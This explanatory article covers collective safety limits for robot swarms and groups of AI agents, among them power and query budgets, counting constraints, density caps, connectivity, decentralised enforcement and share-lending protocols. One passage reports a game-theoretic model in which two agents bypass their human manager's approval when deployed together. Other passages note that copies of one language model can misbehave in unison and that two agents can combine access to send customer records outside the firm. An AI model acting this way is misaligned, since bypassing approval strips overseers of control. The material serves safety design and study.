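# Safety limits for groups of robots and AI agents: how to set, enforce and test them, and where they fail

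## What a collective limit is, and why limits on each member do not add up to one

A collective limit restricts what a group of autonomous robots or software agents does together. A warehouse operator may cap the electrical power that all its robots draw at once, and a firm may cap what its software agents spend between them in a day. Such limits exist because much of the harm a group can do depends on the total or combination of what its members do, which inspecting a single member cannot reveal. Limits on each member are easier to write, build in and test, so they are the natural place to start, and sometimes they are enough. When they are not, there are specific reasons that a designer can look for in advance.

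### Agents, swarms and three levels of limit

An agent is a robot or program that chooses its own actions towards a goal, and a member is an agent that belongs to a group. A delivery drone that plots its own route is an agent, and so is a language model (a program trained on text to produce text) once a company connects the model to its e-mail and booking systems.

Roboticists use "swarm" in a strict sense. *Swarm-Enabling Technology for Multi-Robot Systems* (2017) uses Brambilla and colleagues' definition of a swarm as autonomous robots that sense and communicate locally, have no central control or access to global information, and perform a collective action. The model is the ant colony, which has no "brain" ant, as *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?* (2017) points out. The word has since spread to software, and Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*,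 applies it to language-model agents that coordinated through a shared message board. Both uses fit a looser definition of a swarm as a group of many agents that act together, mostly on local information and without step-by-step direction.

Limits on groups of robots and AI agents come at three levels. An individual limit is a condition on one member, which that member can check by itself. A pairwise limit is a condition on two members at a time. A collective limit is a condition on the group's joint state or actions, which no member can satisfy or check alone. The joint states in which a collective limit holds form its safe set.

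| Level | Robots | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | A delivery drone weighs at most 55 lb | An agent sends a database at most 10 queries a minute |
| Pairwise | Two drones stay at least 10 m apart | Two agents never edit the same file at the same time |
| Collective | One operator's fleet stays below a fixed size | All agents together send at most 200 queries a minute |

The drone's weight and the fleet's size come from a proposed rule, the US Federal Aviation Administration's Part 108, which covers drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), operators who fly under a permit would face limits on both. Anyone can check a drone's weight by weighing it, but checking the fleet's size requires a count across the whole company, because no single drone holds that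 information. The rule is not yet final. It was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

Limits on each pair of members do not add up to a collective limit either. Drones that all keep 10 m apart can still be too many for the airspace over a stadium.

### Forty robots on one circuit

Suppose 40 warehouse robots share a 30 kW charging circuit. Each has a built-in limit of 1 kW and obeys it. When all 40 charge at that limit at once, they draw 40 kW, a third more than the circuit's rating, and the breaker trips.

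An inspector who tests the robots one by one correctly passes all 40, because none has malfunctioned. A more precise limiter in each robot would not prevent the overload, because the individual limits allow a higher total than the collective limit does. Let p₁ to p₄₀ be the power that each robot draws, in kilowatts. The collective limit requires that p₁ + p₂ + … + p₄₀ ≤ 30. The individual limits require only that every pᵢ ≤ 1, so the robots can draw any total up to 40 without breaking them, and any total above 30 overloads the circuit.

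The simplest way individual limits fall short is that quantities add up, which applies to anything with a total, such as money spent, queries sent or weight on a bridge. Different kinds of problems arise when members react alike to the same signal or when their capabilities combine, and these need different remedies.

### Members that react alike

The overload can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose each robot charges half the time, at its full 1 kW, and starts and stops independently of the others. On average, 20 are charging. The chance that 31 or more are charging at any given moment is about 0.034 per cent (the tail of a binomial distribution with 40 trials and probability one half), or roughly half a minute a day.

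Now the operator installs the same money-saving rule in every robot: charge when electricity is cheap. If the cheap tariff covers twelve hours of the day, each robot still charges half the time at 1 kW, and the average total is still 20 kW. But the robots now all charge at the same time, which overloads the circuit for twelve hours a day. An overload was already possible because the robots' loads add up, but the shared price signal makes it happen every day. A test with staggered starting times would have missed this.

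Members that react alike can also break a limit that sets a minimum. If at least five patrol robots must stay on watch, and all of them leave to recharge at the same battery level, none are left on watch within minutes. Something similar happened in San Francisco when many robotaxis stopped at once.

Software agents are especially prone to this because a company can run thousands of copies of one model. Anderson argues from recent incidents that when something in its surroundings causes one copy to misbehave, other copies are likely to do the same. They may pick up the behaviour from each other, or they may work in the same code base and meet the same trigger there. Anderson says part of this reading is speculative, since many details of the main incident are still unpublished. Even without those details, the risk is worth guarding against, because identical programs given similar inputs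 tend to do similar things. The trigger can also be another member's output. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) describes cascades in which language models pass on an early judgment whether or not it is correct.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tests across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure, even where each agent has passed its own evaluation. A single bad input can affect all the agents that run on the same model, even if they belong to different companies that may think of them as separate groups.

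### Capabilities that combine

Some limits concern what a group is able to do, so there is no quantity to add up across its members. For example, a firm might forbid its agents to send customer records outside the company. One agent can read the records but has no outside connection, while another can send messages outside but cannot open the records. Neither can break the rule alone, but together they can if the first is able to pass text to the second.

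Spera (2026) proves the general point in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. The model has a set of capabilities and a list of rules, each of which names capabilities that together produce another one. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything the holder of A can eventually reach. It is found by starting with A, adding the result of every rule whose required capabilities are all present, and repeating until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

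Three capabilities are enough to build the counterexample. Call them u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and let the only rule be that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Then:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, so an agent that holds only u₁ is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, so an agent that holds only u₂ is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, so the two agents together are not.

Safety is "non-compositional", meaning that the union of two safe sets is not always safe. The smallest example needs two ingredients and a result distinct from both.

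A model built from pairwise links, where an arrow from u to v means that u alone is enough to obtain v, does not capture this. An analyst who draws an arrow from u₁ to f wrongly declares the first agent unsafe by itself. An analyst who draws no arrow to f from either u₁ or u₂ has no path to f, even from the two together. With single arrows, anything two agents can reach together, one of them can already reach alone. The analyst can add an artificial node that stands for "u₁ and u₂", as Spera acknowledges, but has to know about the combination first.

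(The "pairs" here are pairs of capabilities. A check that examined both agents together would catch this example. But if f needs three ingredients and three agents hold one each, every pair of agents passes and the trio fails.)

The theorem proves that safe members can form an unsafe group, but not how often this happens. Spera also examined 900 task records from two public collections of multi-tool tasks and found that 42.6 per cent contained at least one step that needed several earlier results at once. This figure measures how common such dependencies are, not how often they cause safety incidents. Most are harmless. For example, booking a flight may need both a price and a visa check. The figure also depends partly on an automatic labelling rule, which human annotators checked only on a sample.

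The theorem still allows checks on the whole group, and the same paper gives one. The check pools the capabilities of all members and looks for a minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one element is removed. The group is unsafe exactly when the pool contains such a set. For a single group, it is simpler to compute the closure of the pool, which takes time proportional to the size of the rule list. An unsafe combination that nobody wrote into the list will pass the check. Pooling can also be too cautious, because it assumes that every member's capabilities are available to all the others, and two agents that cannot exchange anything may be unable to complete an unsafe combination.

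Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians knew the pattern decades ago, and security engineers know it as privilege escalation. But the proof does establish that certifying each agent, however carefully, does not certify the group.

### Who sees an action, and who can block it

If fixed limits on each member cannot guarantee a collective limit, a control has to act on the group while it runs. Its success depends on what it can observe and what it can block. On the overloaded circuit, each robot can measure and reduce its own draw but cannot measure the draw of the other 39. The meter at the breaker measures the total, but the breaker can only cut power to all 40 at once.

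In central enforcement, a component called a coordinator sees requests from all members and approves, refuses or puts them in order. If the group's limit is 30 kW and 29 robots are charging at 1 kW each, the coordinator approves the next request and refuses the one after that until a robot finishes. This arrangement is easy to understand and audit, but every robot depends on a working link to the coordinator.

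Decentralised enforcement gives each member, or each small group, its own supervisor, which can see and control only part of the system. *Decentralized Supervisory Control with Communicating Supervisors Based on Top-Down Coordination Control* (Komenda and Masopust, 2014) sets out when such supervisors can permit exactly what a limit allows, a result it credits to Rudie and Wonham (1992). First, no event that is beyond every supervisor's control, such as a sudden fault, may break the limit. Second, for every controllable step that would break the limit, some supervisor must be able both to block the step and to tell that it would break the limit, meaning that the step would also do so in every history that looks the same to that supervisor.

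Their own example includes a case where this fails. Two events are allowed in one order but not the other. This is like two robots at a narrow door, where robot 1 must go first. Robot 1's supervisor can hold it back but cannot see whether robot 2 has already gone through. Robot 2's supervisor knows that, but has no power over robot 1. Together the supervisors have all the information and control they need to enforce the order, but neither has both.

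Supervisors can solve this problem by communicating. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) describes two ways to do this. The supervisor that detects the problem can alert the one that can act, or a global supervisor can collect the supervisors' observations and send back decisions. Without communication, a supervisor can still keep the group safe by blocking any step that might be unsafe, but it will then block many safe steps too.

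Sending messages also takes resources, and Gallay and Falcone (2021) make this precise in *Decentralized LTL Enforcement*. They require that an enforcer's output never break the rule, that the enforcer intervene only when the rule would otherwise be broken, and that it then change as little as possible. In one of their two methods, the local enforcers search all possible joint corrections, which finds the smallest change but forces the system to synchronise and takes more computation and communication. In the other, each enforcer settles its own part before passing the problem on, which takes less of both but sometimes changes more than necessary.

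Suppose an aisle can hold either one large robot or two small ones, and all three request entry. The smallest correction is to refuse the large robot and admit the two small ones. But if the large robot's enforcer decides first, it admits the robot because a legal outcome with that robot inside still exists. The enforcers of both small robots must then refuse. The aisle is safe in both cases, but the first refuses one robot and the second refuses two.

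Both methods assume that messages arrive reliably and in order, that no enforcer sends false information, and that the system pauses after each event until the enforcers have dealt with it. A warehouse with good wiring may come close to meeting these conditions, but drones flying in wind and radio interference will not.

### When individual limits are enough

The members of a group need no coordinator and no messages when their individual worst cases add up to no more than the collective limit. If each of the 40 robots is capped at 0.7 kW, the total can never exceed 28 kW. It doesn't matter whether the robots react alike, because that total already covers all of them charging at once. The 0.7 kW is each robot's share, the part of the collective limit that it may use without requesting permission.

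The guarantee holds only if the sum includes everything on the circuit and the number of robots is known. A 3 kW conveyor left out of the sum would exceed the 2 kW margin. At 0.7 kW each, 42 robots draw at most 29.4 kW, but a 43rd could raise the total to 30.1 kW, above the circuit's 30 kW limit. Fixed limits on each robot also leave capacity unused. When only five robots are charging, they draw 3.5 kW in total and still charge at the reduced rate.

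Something similar is true of capabilities. If a forbidden result needs an outside connection, and no member has or can get one, no combination of members can produce that result. The firm gives up whatever useful work the connection would have allowed.

Each member must also keep to its limit in a group as well as alone. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) presents a model in which this fails. An agent in the model can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. Two agents each control an advertising campaign under one manager, who knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them 40 to 60.

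With the other agent switched off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. When both are switched on, both act and bypass the manager. The first agent does better by acting whether the second acts (−0.10 against −0.18) or waits (0.41 against 0.39). Given that the first acts, the second also does better by acting (0.10 against 0.03). They act because waiting would leave the manager free to approve just the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

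The margins are small, and the agents are a mathematical model, not trained systems. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that if the value of two joint actions is the sum of their separate values, agents that defer alone also defer together, because neither agent's action changes the other's comparison between waiting and acting. When the values do not add up this way, testing one agent alone gives weak evidence of how it will behave in a group. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends testing all the agents together, in the configuration in which they will run and over many rounds of interaction, because failures of this kind often take time to appear.

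## Stating the limit precisely

To test a whole group against a limit, an inspector needs a condition that is clearly true or false of what the group did. "Not too many robots near people" is too vague, because two inspectors could watch the same warehouse and disagree about whether the robots had kept to it.

The operator has to decide what to count, where, over what time, and how much failure to tolerate. Suppose people work in a packing area marked by a painted line. The operator might count every robot with any part inside the line, at every moment of the working day, and never accept more than five. Other choices would allow different behaviour. Counting robots by their centres would miss one whose arm reaches over the line. A 3 m circle that moves with each person would follow the danger more closely than a painted line, but the operator would have to know where everyone is standing.

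The choice of what to count can matter as much as the number. *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots* (2026) describes tiny robots in an arena 80 cm square. Fifty robots take up about 11 per cent of the floor if only their bodies are counted, and about 30 per cent if a safety buffer around each one is included. If the robots must stay 7 cm apart, the arena is full at 137 robots. Their bodies then cover only about 30 per cent of the floor, so an operator who measured bodies alone would think there was plenty of room.

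### Counts and sums

Nilsson and Ozay (2017), in *Control Synthesis for Permutation-Symmetric High-Dimensional Systems With Counting Constraints*, give the basic form. A counting constraint consists of a set X of situations and a bound R. Let 1ₓ(i) equal 1 if member i is in one of those situations and 0 otherwise. For a group of n members, the constraint is

1ₓ(1) + 1ₓ(2) + … + 1ₓ(n) ≤ R.

For the packing area, X is "inside the line" and R is 5. X can also include what a robot is doing, such as "inside the line and moving faster than 1 m/s".

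The same form covers minimums, since "at least 5 of the 40 patrol robots are on watch" means the same as "at most 35 are off watch". Setting R to 0 gives a limit that applies to every member. Nilsson and Ozay use all three kinds of limit on household appliances such as fridges and water heaters. The number switched on must stay between two bounds, to protect the grid and use the available renewable power, and no appliance may leave its temperature range.

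A counting constraint doesn't depend on which members are in X, so a planner only needs to track how many are in each state. This is how Nilsson and Ozay could plan for 10,000 on-off units at once.

When members use different amounts of something, the limit must apply to their total use, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≤ B. On the charging circuit, B was 30 kW. A limit of "at most 30 robots charging" is safe there only because no robot draws more than 1 kW. If the operator fits 20 of the 40 robots with 2 kW chargers, 30 charging robots can draw 50 kW without exceeding that limit.

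### Density caps over a grid

A designer can divide the area a large swarm covers into cells, usually called bins, and cap the share of the swarm in each. Let xᵢ(t) be the share in bin i at time t, and dᵢ the cap for that bin. The limit is xᵢ(t) ≤ dᵢ for every bin at every time. Demir, Açıkmeşe and Pehlivantürk (2014), in *Density Control for Decentralized Autonomous Agents with Conflict Avoidance*, explain why this helps drones avoid collisions. Each drone can dodge a few neighbours, but above some number its avoidance software can no longer guarantee a collision-free path.

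Each robot carries the same table M and moves without negotiating with the others over space. The entry Mᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from bin j to bin i at the next step. At each step, a robot looks up its current bin, draws a random number and moves accordingly. This is a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state, and the share of the swarm in each bin follows x(t+1) = Mx(t). The designer computes M so that any distribution that starts within the caps stays within them.

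Demirer, El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2016) tried a version of this in *Safe Markov Chains for Density Control of ON/OFF Agents with Observed Transitions*, using a simulation with 3,000 robots and eight bins. The robots started in two corner bins, and 88 per cent of them had to end up in three bins on the far side. Three bins on the way had caps of 12 to 15 per cent. Adding the caps to the design kept the average density below all three, which it had otherwise exceeded, but the swarm took longer to arrive. Demirer and colleagues point out that ordinary route planning can cause the same crowding, because robots that start together and all take the shortest path will fill the same bins. They also give a formula for limiting how fast a bin fills or empties: −fᵢ ≤ xᵢ(t+1) − xᵢ(t) ≤ fᵢ.

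However, xᵢ is the probability that any one robot is in bin i, so the cap limits the expected number of robots there, and the actual number varies around that expected number. Suppose xᵢ equals a cap of 12 per cent. With 3,000 independent robots, the expected number is 360 and the standard deviation is about 18, so the count is above 360 roughly half the time but seldom more than 15 per cent above it. With 30 robots, the expected number is 3.6, and six or more are in the bin about 14 per cent of the time.

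*Probabilistic and Distributed Control of a Large-Scale Swarm of Autonomous Agents* (2014) gives a general bound. Once a swarm of m robots has settled, the chance that a bin's actual share differs from its planned share by ε or more is at most 1/(4mε²). For an error of five percentage points, the bound is 3.3 per cent with 3,000 robots and 100 per cent with 100 robots, so it guarantees nothing for the smaller swarm.

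A density cap can also stand in for a minimum distance. In *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control*, Gao, Pascual and colleagues (2026) treat the swarm as a smooth probability density over space. They prove that if this density never exceeds ε divided by the area of a circle of radius d, two robots picked at random are closer than d with probability at most ε. This probability applies to one pair, and a group of 100 robots has 4,950 pairs. With ε at 1 per cent, an average of up to 49.5 pairs could therefore be too close at any moment. Reducing that upper limit to 0.01 pairs requires an ε of about two in a million.

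### Never, rarely or on average

Let N(t) be the number of robots in the packing area at time t. "At most five" could mean any of these:

- A hard limit: N(t) ≤ 5 at every moment.
- A probabilistic limit: at any given moment, N(t) ≤ 5 with probability at least, say, 99.9 per cent.
- An average limit: the expected value of N(t) is at most 5.

Suppose 100 robots are each in the area with probability 0.03, independently. The mean is 3, well within the average limit. But the chance that six or more are there at once is about 8 per cent, so the group fails both the hard limit and the probabilistic one. To bring that chance below 0.1 per cent, the operator would have to cut each robot's probability to about 0.011, which lowers the mean to 1.1.

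An 8 per cent chance of a breach at any one moment can mean a much higher chance over a day. If the robots' positions were independent from one hour to the next, an inspector who checked once an hour would have an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one breach in a day. A probabilistic limit therefore has to specify whether its probability applies to a single moment or to a whole day.

These figures also depend on the robots moving independently. The table keeps each robot's probability at 0.03 and changes only whether they travel together.

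| How the 100 robots move | Mean number inside | Time with more than 5 inside | Mean number inside at those times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3 | 8% | 6.6 |
| In ten groups of ten | 3 | 26% | 11.4 |
| All together | 3 | 3% | 100 |

The average limit does not distinguish between these groups. Breaches are less likely when all the robots travel together than when they move independently, so travelling together looks safer if only the probability of a breach is measured, but each breach puts 100 robots among the packers. If larger breaches do more harm, the operator should limit their size as well as their frequency.

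Average limits suit harms that grow in proportion to the total, such as an electricity bill. They work poorly for a circuit breaker, which trips when the peak is too high, even if the average is low.

### Staying in one network

Some groups must stay in contact, so that a message from any robot can reach every other, if necessary through robots in between. The usual way to express this as a number comes from graph theory. Suppose four robots stand in a line and each can reach only its neighbours by radio, so the links are 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. The graph Laplacian L is a matrix with each robot's number of links on the diagonal, −1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere:

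```
 1  -1   0   0
-1   2  -1   0
 0  -1   2  -1
 0   0  -1   1
```

The eigenvalues of L, the numbers λ for which Lv = λv has a nonzero solution v, are 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414. The smallest is always 0. The second-smallest, λ₂, is positive exactly when the network is connected, as *Connectivity Maintenance and Recovery for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2025) sets out. The collective limit is therefore λ₂ > 0.

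This works because of how λ₂ is defined. Each robot is assigned a number, and the squared differences across the links are added up: (v₁ − v₂)² + (v₂ − v₃)² + (v₃ − v₄)². λ₂ is the smallest value this sum can take when the four numbers add up to 0 and their squares add up to 1. If the link 2–3 fails, robots 1 and 2 can have the number ½ and robots 3 and 4 the number −½. Each remaining link then joins two equal numbers, so the sum and λ₂ are both 0. In a connected network, the sum can be 0 only if all the numbers are equal, which the two conditions rule out, so λ₂ is positive.

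With the link broken, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) states that the number of zeros equals the number of separate pieces and that a larger λ₂ lets a network reach agreement faster.

A larger λ₂ does not always make a network harder to split. If robot 1 links directly to the other three, which have no links between them, λ₂ is 1. This is higher than for the line, but losing robot 1 still isolates all the others. Closing the line into a ring gives a λ₂ of 2, and the ring stays connected after the loss of any one robot. Unless every pair has a direct link, λ₂ is at most the smallest number of robots whose loss would split the network. An operator who wants the group to stay connected after losing any one robot can therefore require λ₂ > 1. This is stricter than necessary for large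 groups, since a ring of 12 robots also stays connected after any single loss and has a λ₂ of only 0.27.

Measuring λ₂ from inside the swarm is harder. *Failure-Tolerant Connectivity Maintenance for Robot Swarms* (2019) warns that robots need many rounds of messages to estimate it together, and that noise makes the estimate brittle. An inspector who has a list of the links and only needs to know whether the swarm is connected can start at one robot and check whether the links lead to all the others. λ₂ is more useful to controllers that keep robots connected while they move, because it also measures how well connected the robots are.

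### Order and timing

Some limits concern the order of events, such as "no robot enters the cell until the gate is locked". Temporal logic expresses these by adding operators such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U) to ordinary true-or-false statements. Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay (2018), in *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics*, combine it with counting. They write [a, m] for "at least m robots satisfy a". With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", "always at least two and at most five robots in the zone" becomes

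□([zone, 2] ∧ ¬[zone, 6]).

Writing a rule this way can show that a plain sentence has two meanings. "At most five robots may enter the zone" could mean □¬[zone, 6], which forbids six robots from being there at the same time, or ¬[◇zone, 6], which forbids a sixth robot from ever entering, even if the first five have left. Sahin and colleagues draw the same distinction for minimums. The formula □◇[a, m] requires m robots to be in place together, again and again, while [□◇a, m] requires m robots that each keep coming back, perhaps never at the same time. Two robots that have to lift a crate together need the first formula.

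A schedule that meets the limit as planned can also exceed it if robots run late. When one robot is due to leave the zone just as another enters, a slightly late departure puts six inside. Sahin and colleagues therefore look for plans that still work when the robots get out of sync by up to a fixed number of steps. For most tasks, no plan can tolerate unlimited delay, so the operator has to know how late a robot can be.

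### Centre and spread

Planning a path for every robot soon takes too long as the group grows. In tests reported in *Swarm-STL* (Cheng, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a method that plans for each robot separately took 0.6 seconds for four robots and 141 seconds for six, and found no answer within 15 minutes for seven. The paper's own method plans for groups of robots instead, and describes each group by its centre and an ellipse (in three dimensions, an ellipsoid) that encloses all its members. With four groups, it took between 36 and 45 seconds whether there were four robots or eight.

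Kloetzer and Belta (2006), in *Hierarchical Abstractions for Robotic Swarms*, had already reduced a whole swarm to its centre μ and its spread σ. If rᵢ is the position of robot i, then

μ = (r₁ + … + r_N)/N and σ = √((|r₁ − μ|² + … + |r_N − μ|²)/N).

For 30 robots on a plane, this replaces 60 coordinates with three numbers. In their example, the centre must visit region R₁, and until then no two robots may come within 0.03 of each other. The swarm must then move its centre to region R₂, cover more area than it did at the start, and stay that way. All the robots shift and scale together, so every distance grows in proportion to σ, and the minimum distance becomes σ > 0.54. The task, apart from the standing rules on obstacles and spacing, is

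(σ > 0.54) U (μ ∈ R₁ ∧ ◇□(μ ∈ R₂ ∧ σ > σ(0))).

However, the summary gives little information about any single robot. Suppose 99 robots stand at one point and one is 50 m away. The spread is only about 5 m, the same as if every robot were 5 m from the centre. One robot can be as far as σ√(N − 1) from the centre. Kloetzer and Belta rule out stragglers by making every robot keep its relative position. Cheng and colleagues give all members of a group the same acceleration, so that their spacing stays fixed while the group travels. Both guarantees fail if a robot has a weak motor or meets a gust of wind, so an inspector should also measure the distance to the farthest robot.

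Counting by groups also makes caps stricter. Under a cap of five, the rules in Swarm-STL let a group of up to five into the zone only if every other group is outside. Two groups of two could not enter together, although four robots would be within the cap. Every member of the other groups must be outside, and the inequalities that Cheng and colleagues use in planning do require this. Negating "the whole group is inside" would not be enough, because the negation is true even when 29 of a group's 30 robots are in the zone.

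### Mistakes in the statement

If a limit is badly stated, every robot can obey it and the harm can still happen. This is often because the limit uses a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure than the harm itself. For example, a limit on the number of robots in the packing area can allow five fast-moving robots but forbid ten parked ones, even though the five may be more dangerous. A connectivity limit that treats any two robots within 50 m as linked can be met even when a wall blocks the radio signal between them. A designer can look for such gaps by trying to describe an accident in which the limit still holds.

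Another cause is a time window that permits bursts. Suppose a firm's software agents may together send a database 200 queries a minute, and the counter resets every minute. They can send 200 in the last second of one minute and 200 in the first second of the next, or 400 in two seconds. Counting over every 60-second span prevents this, but 200 queries in one second would still be allowed. If the database cannot handle that, the firm also needs a per-second cap.

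A group can also meet a limit at every check and break it in between, as Nilsson and Ozay point out. They suggest adding a margin based on how the members move. If robots travel at up to 2 m/s and the monitor checks once a second, it should count every robot within 2 m of the packing area as inside. A robot farther away cannot get in before the next check, so the monitor gives warning before a breach. A 1 m margin would still reveal every breach, because there is always a check within half a second of it, but that check might come after the breach.

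A limit can also leave a group with no permitted fallback state, the condition its members enter when they cannot continue normally. Suppose at most five robots may stand still in a fire lane, and every robot stops where it is if it loses radio contact. If the radio fails while 12 are crossing, all 12 stop and break the limit, although each did what its designers intended. Capping the number of robots in the lane at five, whether moving or stopped, prevents this.

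Density caps can be impossible to meet. If a grid has four bins and each may hold at most 20 per cent of the swarm, there is no room for a fifth of the robots. Demir and colleagues therefore require the caps to add up to more than 100 per cent. Even then, a swarm that is within its caps now may break them later. *Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* (2019) shows how to compute the starting distributions from which a swarm following a given movement table will never break its caps, which is one way of proving that a stated limit holds.

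For the packing area, "not too many robots near people" can be rewritten as a limit that an inspector could test: "From 08:00 to 18:00, at every one-second check, at most five robots, moving or stopped, have any part of their body inside the painted line or within 2 m of it." This limit still depends on the packers staying inside the line.

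## Dividing a shared total: budgets, counts and rates

A limit such as "at most 30 kW in total" doesn't specify how much each member may use. Suppose ten warehouse robots share a 30 kW charging circuit, and each can draw up to 10 kW. Three have nearly empty batteries and need 8 kW each, while the other seven need nothing. The circuit can supply the 24 kW they need, but the robots must have a way to let those three draw more than an equal share of 3 kW.

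### Four ways to share 30 kW

With fixed shares, each robot may draw at most 3 kW. The robots exchange no messages, so a broken radio link makes no difference. But the three empty robots get only 9 kW between them, and 21 kW goes unused.

Another option is a token, a message carrying the number of free kilowatts that the robots pass around in a ring. The number starts at 30. A robot that needs 8 kW waits for the token, lowers the number by 8 and passes it on, then adds the 8 back when it has finished. Only the token's holder can change the number, so two robots can never claim the same kilowatt. A full lap takes ten messages, even when no robot needs power. If the token disappears, no robot can start charging until someone issues a new one. If the old token was only late, the group then has two. With 24 kW in use and both tokens showing 6 kW free, the group can reach 36 kW.

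Robots can also lend their shares. Each starts with 3 kW, and a robot that needs 8 kW borrows 3 kW from one idle robot and 2 kW from another. This takes four messages, including the replies. A robot that needs 3 kW or less sends no messages. If the links fail, each robot keeps the share it has at that moment, so a lender may be left with no share until contact returns.

The last option is a coordinator. A robot sends a request, receives an approval and reports when it has finished, so each charge takes three messages. If the robot loses contact while charging, the coordinator has to keep its 8 kW reserved, because the robot may still be charging. A time limit on each approval, called a lease, solves this. The robot must stop when the lease runs out, and the coordinator can reuse the power after a short wait that allows for differences between their clocks.

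| Procedure | Messages for one robot to get 8 kW | Power the three robots get | When a link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | None, but it gets only 3 kW | 9 kW | Nothing changes |
| Token | Up to 10 | 24 kW | A lost token stops all new charging |
| Lending | 4, if the first two lenders agree | 24 kW | Each robot keeps its current share |
| Coordinator | 2, and 1 more on finishing | 24 kW | The robot cannot start, or its power stays reserved until its lease ends |

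For ten robots that each charge a few times a day, three messages per charge add almost no traffic, so a coordinator is usually the best choice. Fixed shares suit groups that often lose contact. All four procedures assume that members report their use correctly.

### Why flexible sharing needs messages

Suppose the robots never communicate, and let mᵢ be the most that robot i ever draws. One robot's battery level does not depend on another's, so all ten could draw their maximum at the same time. To stay within the limit, m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₀ must be at most 30 kW. Any rule that keeps the group within 30 kW without communication therefore in effect gives each robot a fixed share.

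The shares need not be equal. If the robots have synchronised clocks, the shares can also change on a timetable. For example, five robots could draw up to 6 kW each in the morning, and the other five could do so in the afternoon. But the shares cannot adjust to demand. If one robot may draw 10 kW whenever it needs to, the other nine have only 20 kW between them, even while the first is idle. A meter that all the robots can read would help, but it is a form of communication, because each robot learns from it how much power the others are using.

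*Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) proves a more general result about databases that keep copies on several servers. Two servers start from the same valid state, and each accepts changes that keep its own copy valid. If merging the two copies always gives a valid state, the servers can work without coordinating. If some merge gives an invalid state, the servers must coordinate unless they sometimes refuse changes that look valid locally or let the copies stay different forever.

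An upper limit on a growing total fails this test. With 28 kW in use, two servers can each approve 2 kW more. Each server's copy of the total shows 30 kW, but the merged total is 32 kW. Reductions pass the test, so a robot can lower its draw without coordinating. The reverse is true for a minimum, such as five patrol robots on watch. Robots can join the watch freely but must coordinate before leaving. With fixed shares, robots avoid coordination by rejecting changes that look valid. A robot with a 3 kW share won't draw a fourth kilowatt even if it has data showing that the circuit is almost idle.

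Coordination can slow software considerably. In one test, servers handled over 12 million transactions a second without coordination and about 1.1 million with locks, even when each transaction involved only one server. When a transaction involved several servers, the rate with locks fell more than a thousandfold. Distance also limits the rate. If servers in Virginia and Oregon must agree on each change to the same item, they can make only about 12 changes a second.

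A designer can reduce coordination by checking which limits need it. Bailis and colleagues examined the twelve consistency rules in a standard benchmark that imitates a wholesale supplier, and found that ten needed no coordination. The other two required order numbers to run in sequence. They confined that numbering to a single server, which let them process new orders 25 times faster than earlier systems had. But the check protects only the rules that someone has written down, so the system can still break a rule that was left out.

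### Moving shares without breaking the limit

Lending is safe only if the steps happen in the right order. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina (1994) worked out that order for databases at separate sites in *The Demarcation Protocol*. In their example, two air bases have 80 planes each and must keep at least 100 between them. If each base promises to keep at least 50, each can send out 30 without asking the other. A base that wants to send out more must first get the other to raise its own minimum.

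For an upper limit, the lender must reduce its share before the borrower increases its own. Suppose robot 2 lends its 3 kW to robot 1:

1. Robot 2 checks that it is drawing nothing and lowers its own limit from 3 kW to 0. The ten limits now add up to 27 kW.
2. Robot 2 sends robot 1 a message that allows it to add 3 kW.
3. Robot 1 raises its limit from 3 kW to 6 kW, and the limits again add up to 30 kW.

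If the message is lost, the group loses the use of 3 kW but stays within the cap. If the order were reversed, the limits would add up to 33 kW until robot 2 lowered its own, and would stay at that total if the message to robot 2 never arrived.

The proof follows the same reasoning. Every increase in one limit comes after an equal reduction in another, so the sum can never rise above its starting value. The messages carry changes ("add 3") instead of new values ("set to 6"), so they can arrive in any order. But if robot 1 receives the same message twice and acts on both copies, it adds 6 kW after a reduction of only 3 kW, so each message needs a serial number that lets the robot discard repeats. In a group of three or more, the lender must also say which member gets the power, or two robots could claim it.

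The protocol doesn't specify when a member should ask for more or how much it should be given. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina suggest that a member ask when it gets close to its limit, and that the unused amount be divided evenly. When the group is near its cap, most requests will fail, so they recommend waiting before trying again.

They also compared the protocol with two-phase commit, a standard method in which all sites lock the data and agree before any of them makes a change. The protocol handled 83 per cent more short transactions per second when they stayed within their limits. When every transaction initially reached its limit and had to wait for more room, responses were still 33 per cent faster. With longer transactions, the gains fell to 25 and 17 per cent. These figures come from a mathematical model of two sites, not from measurements.

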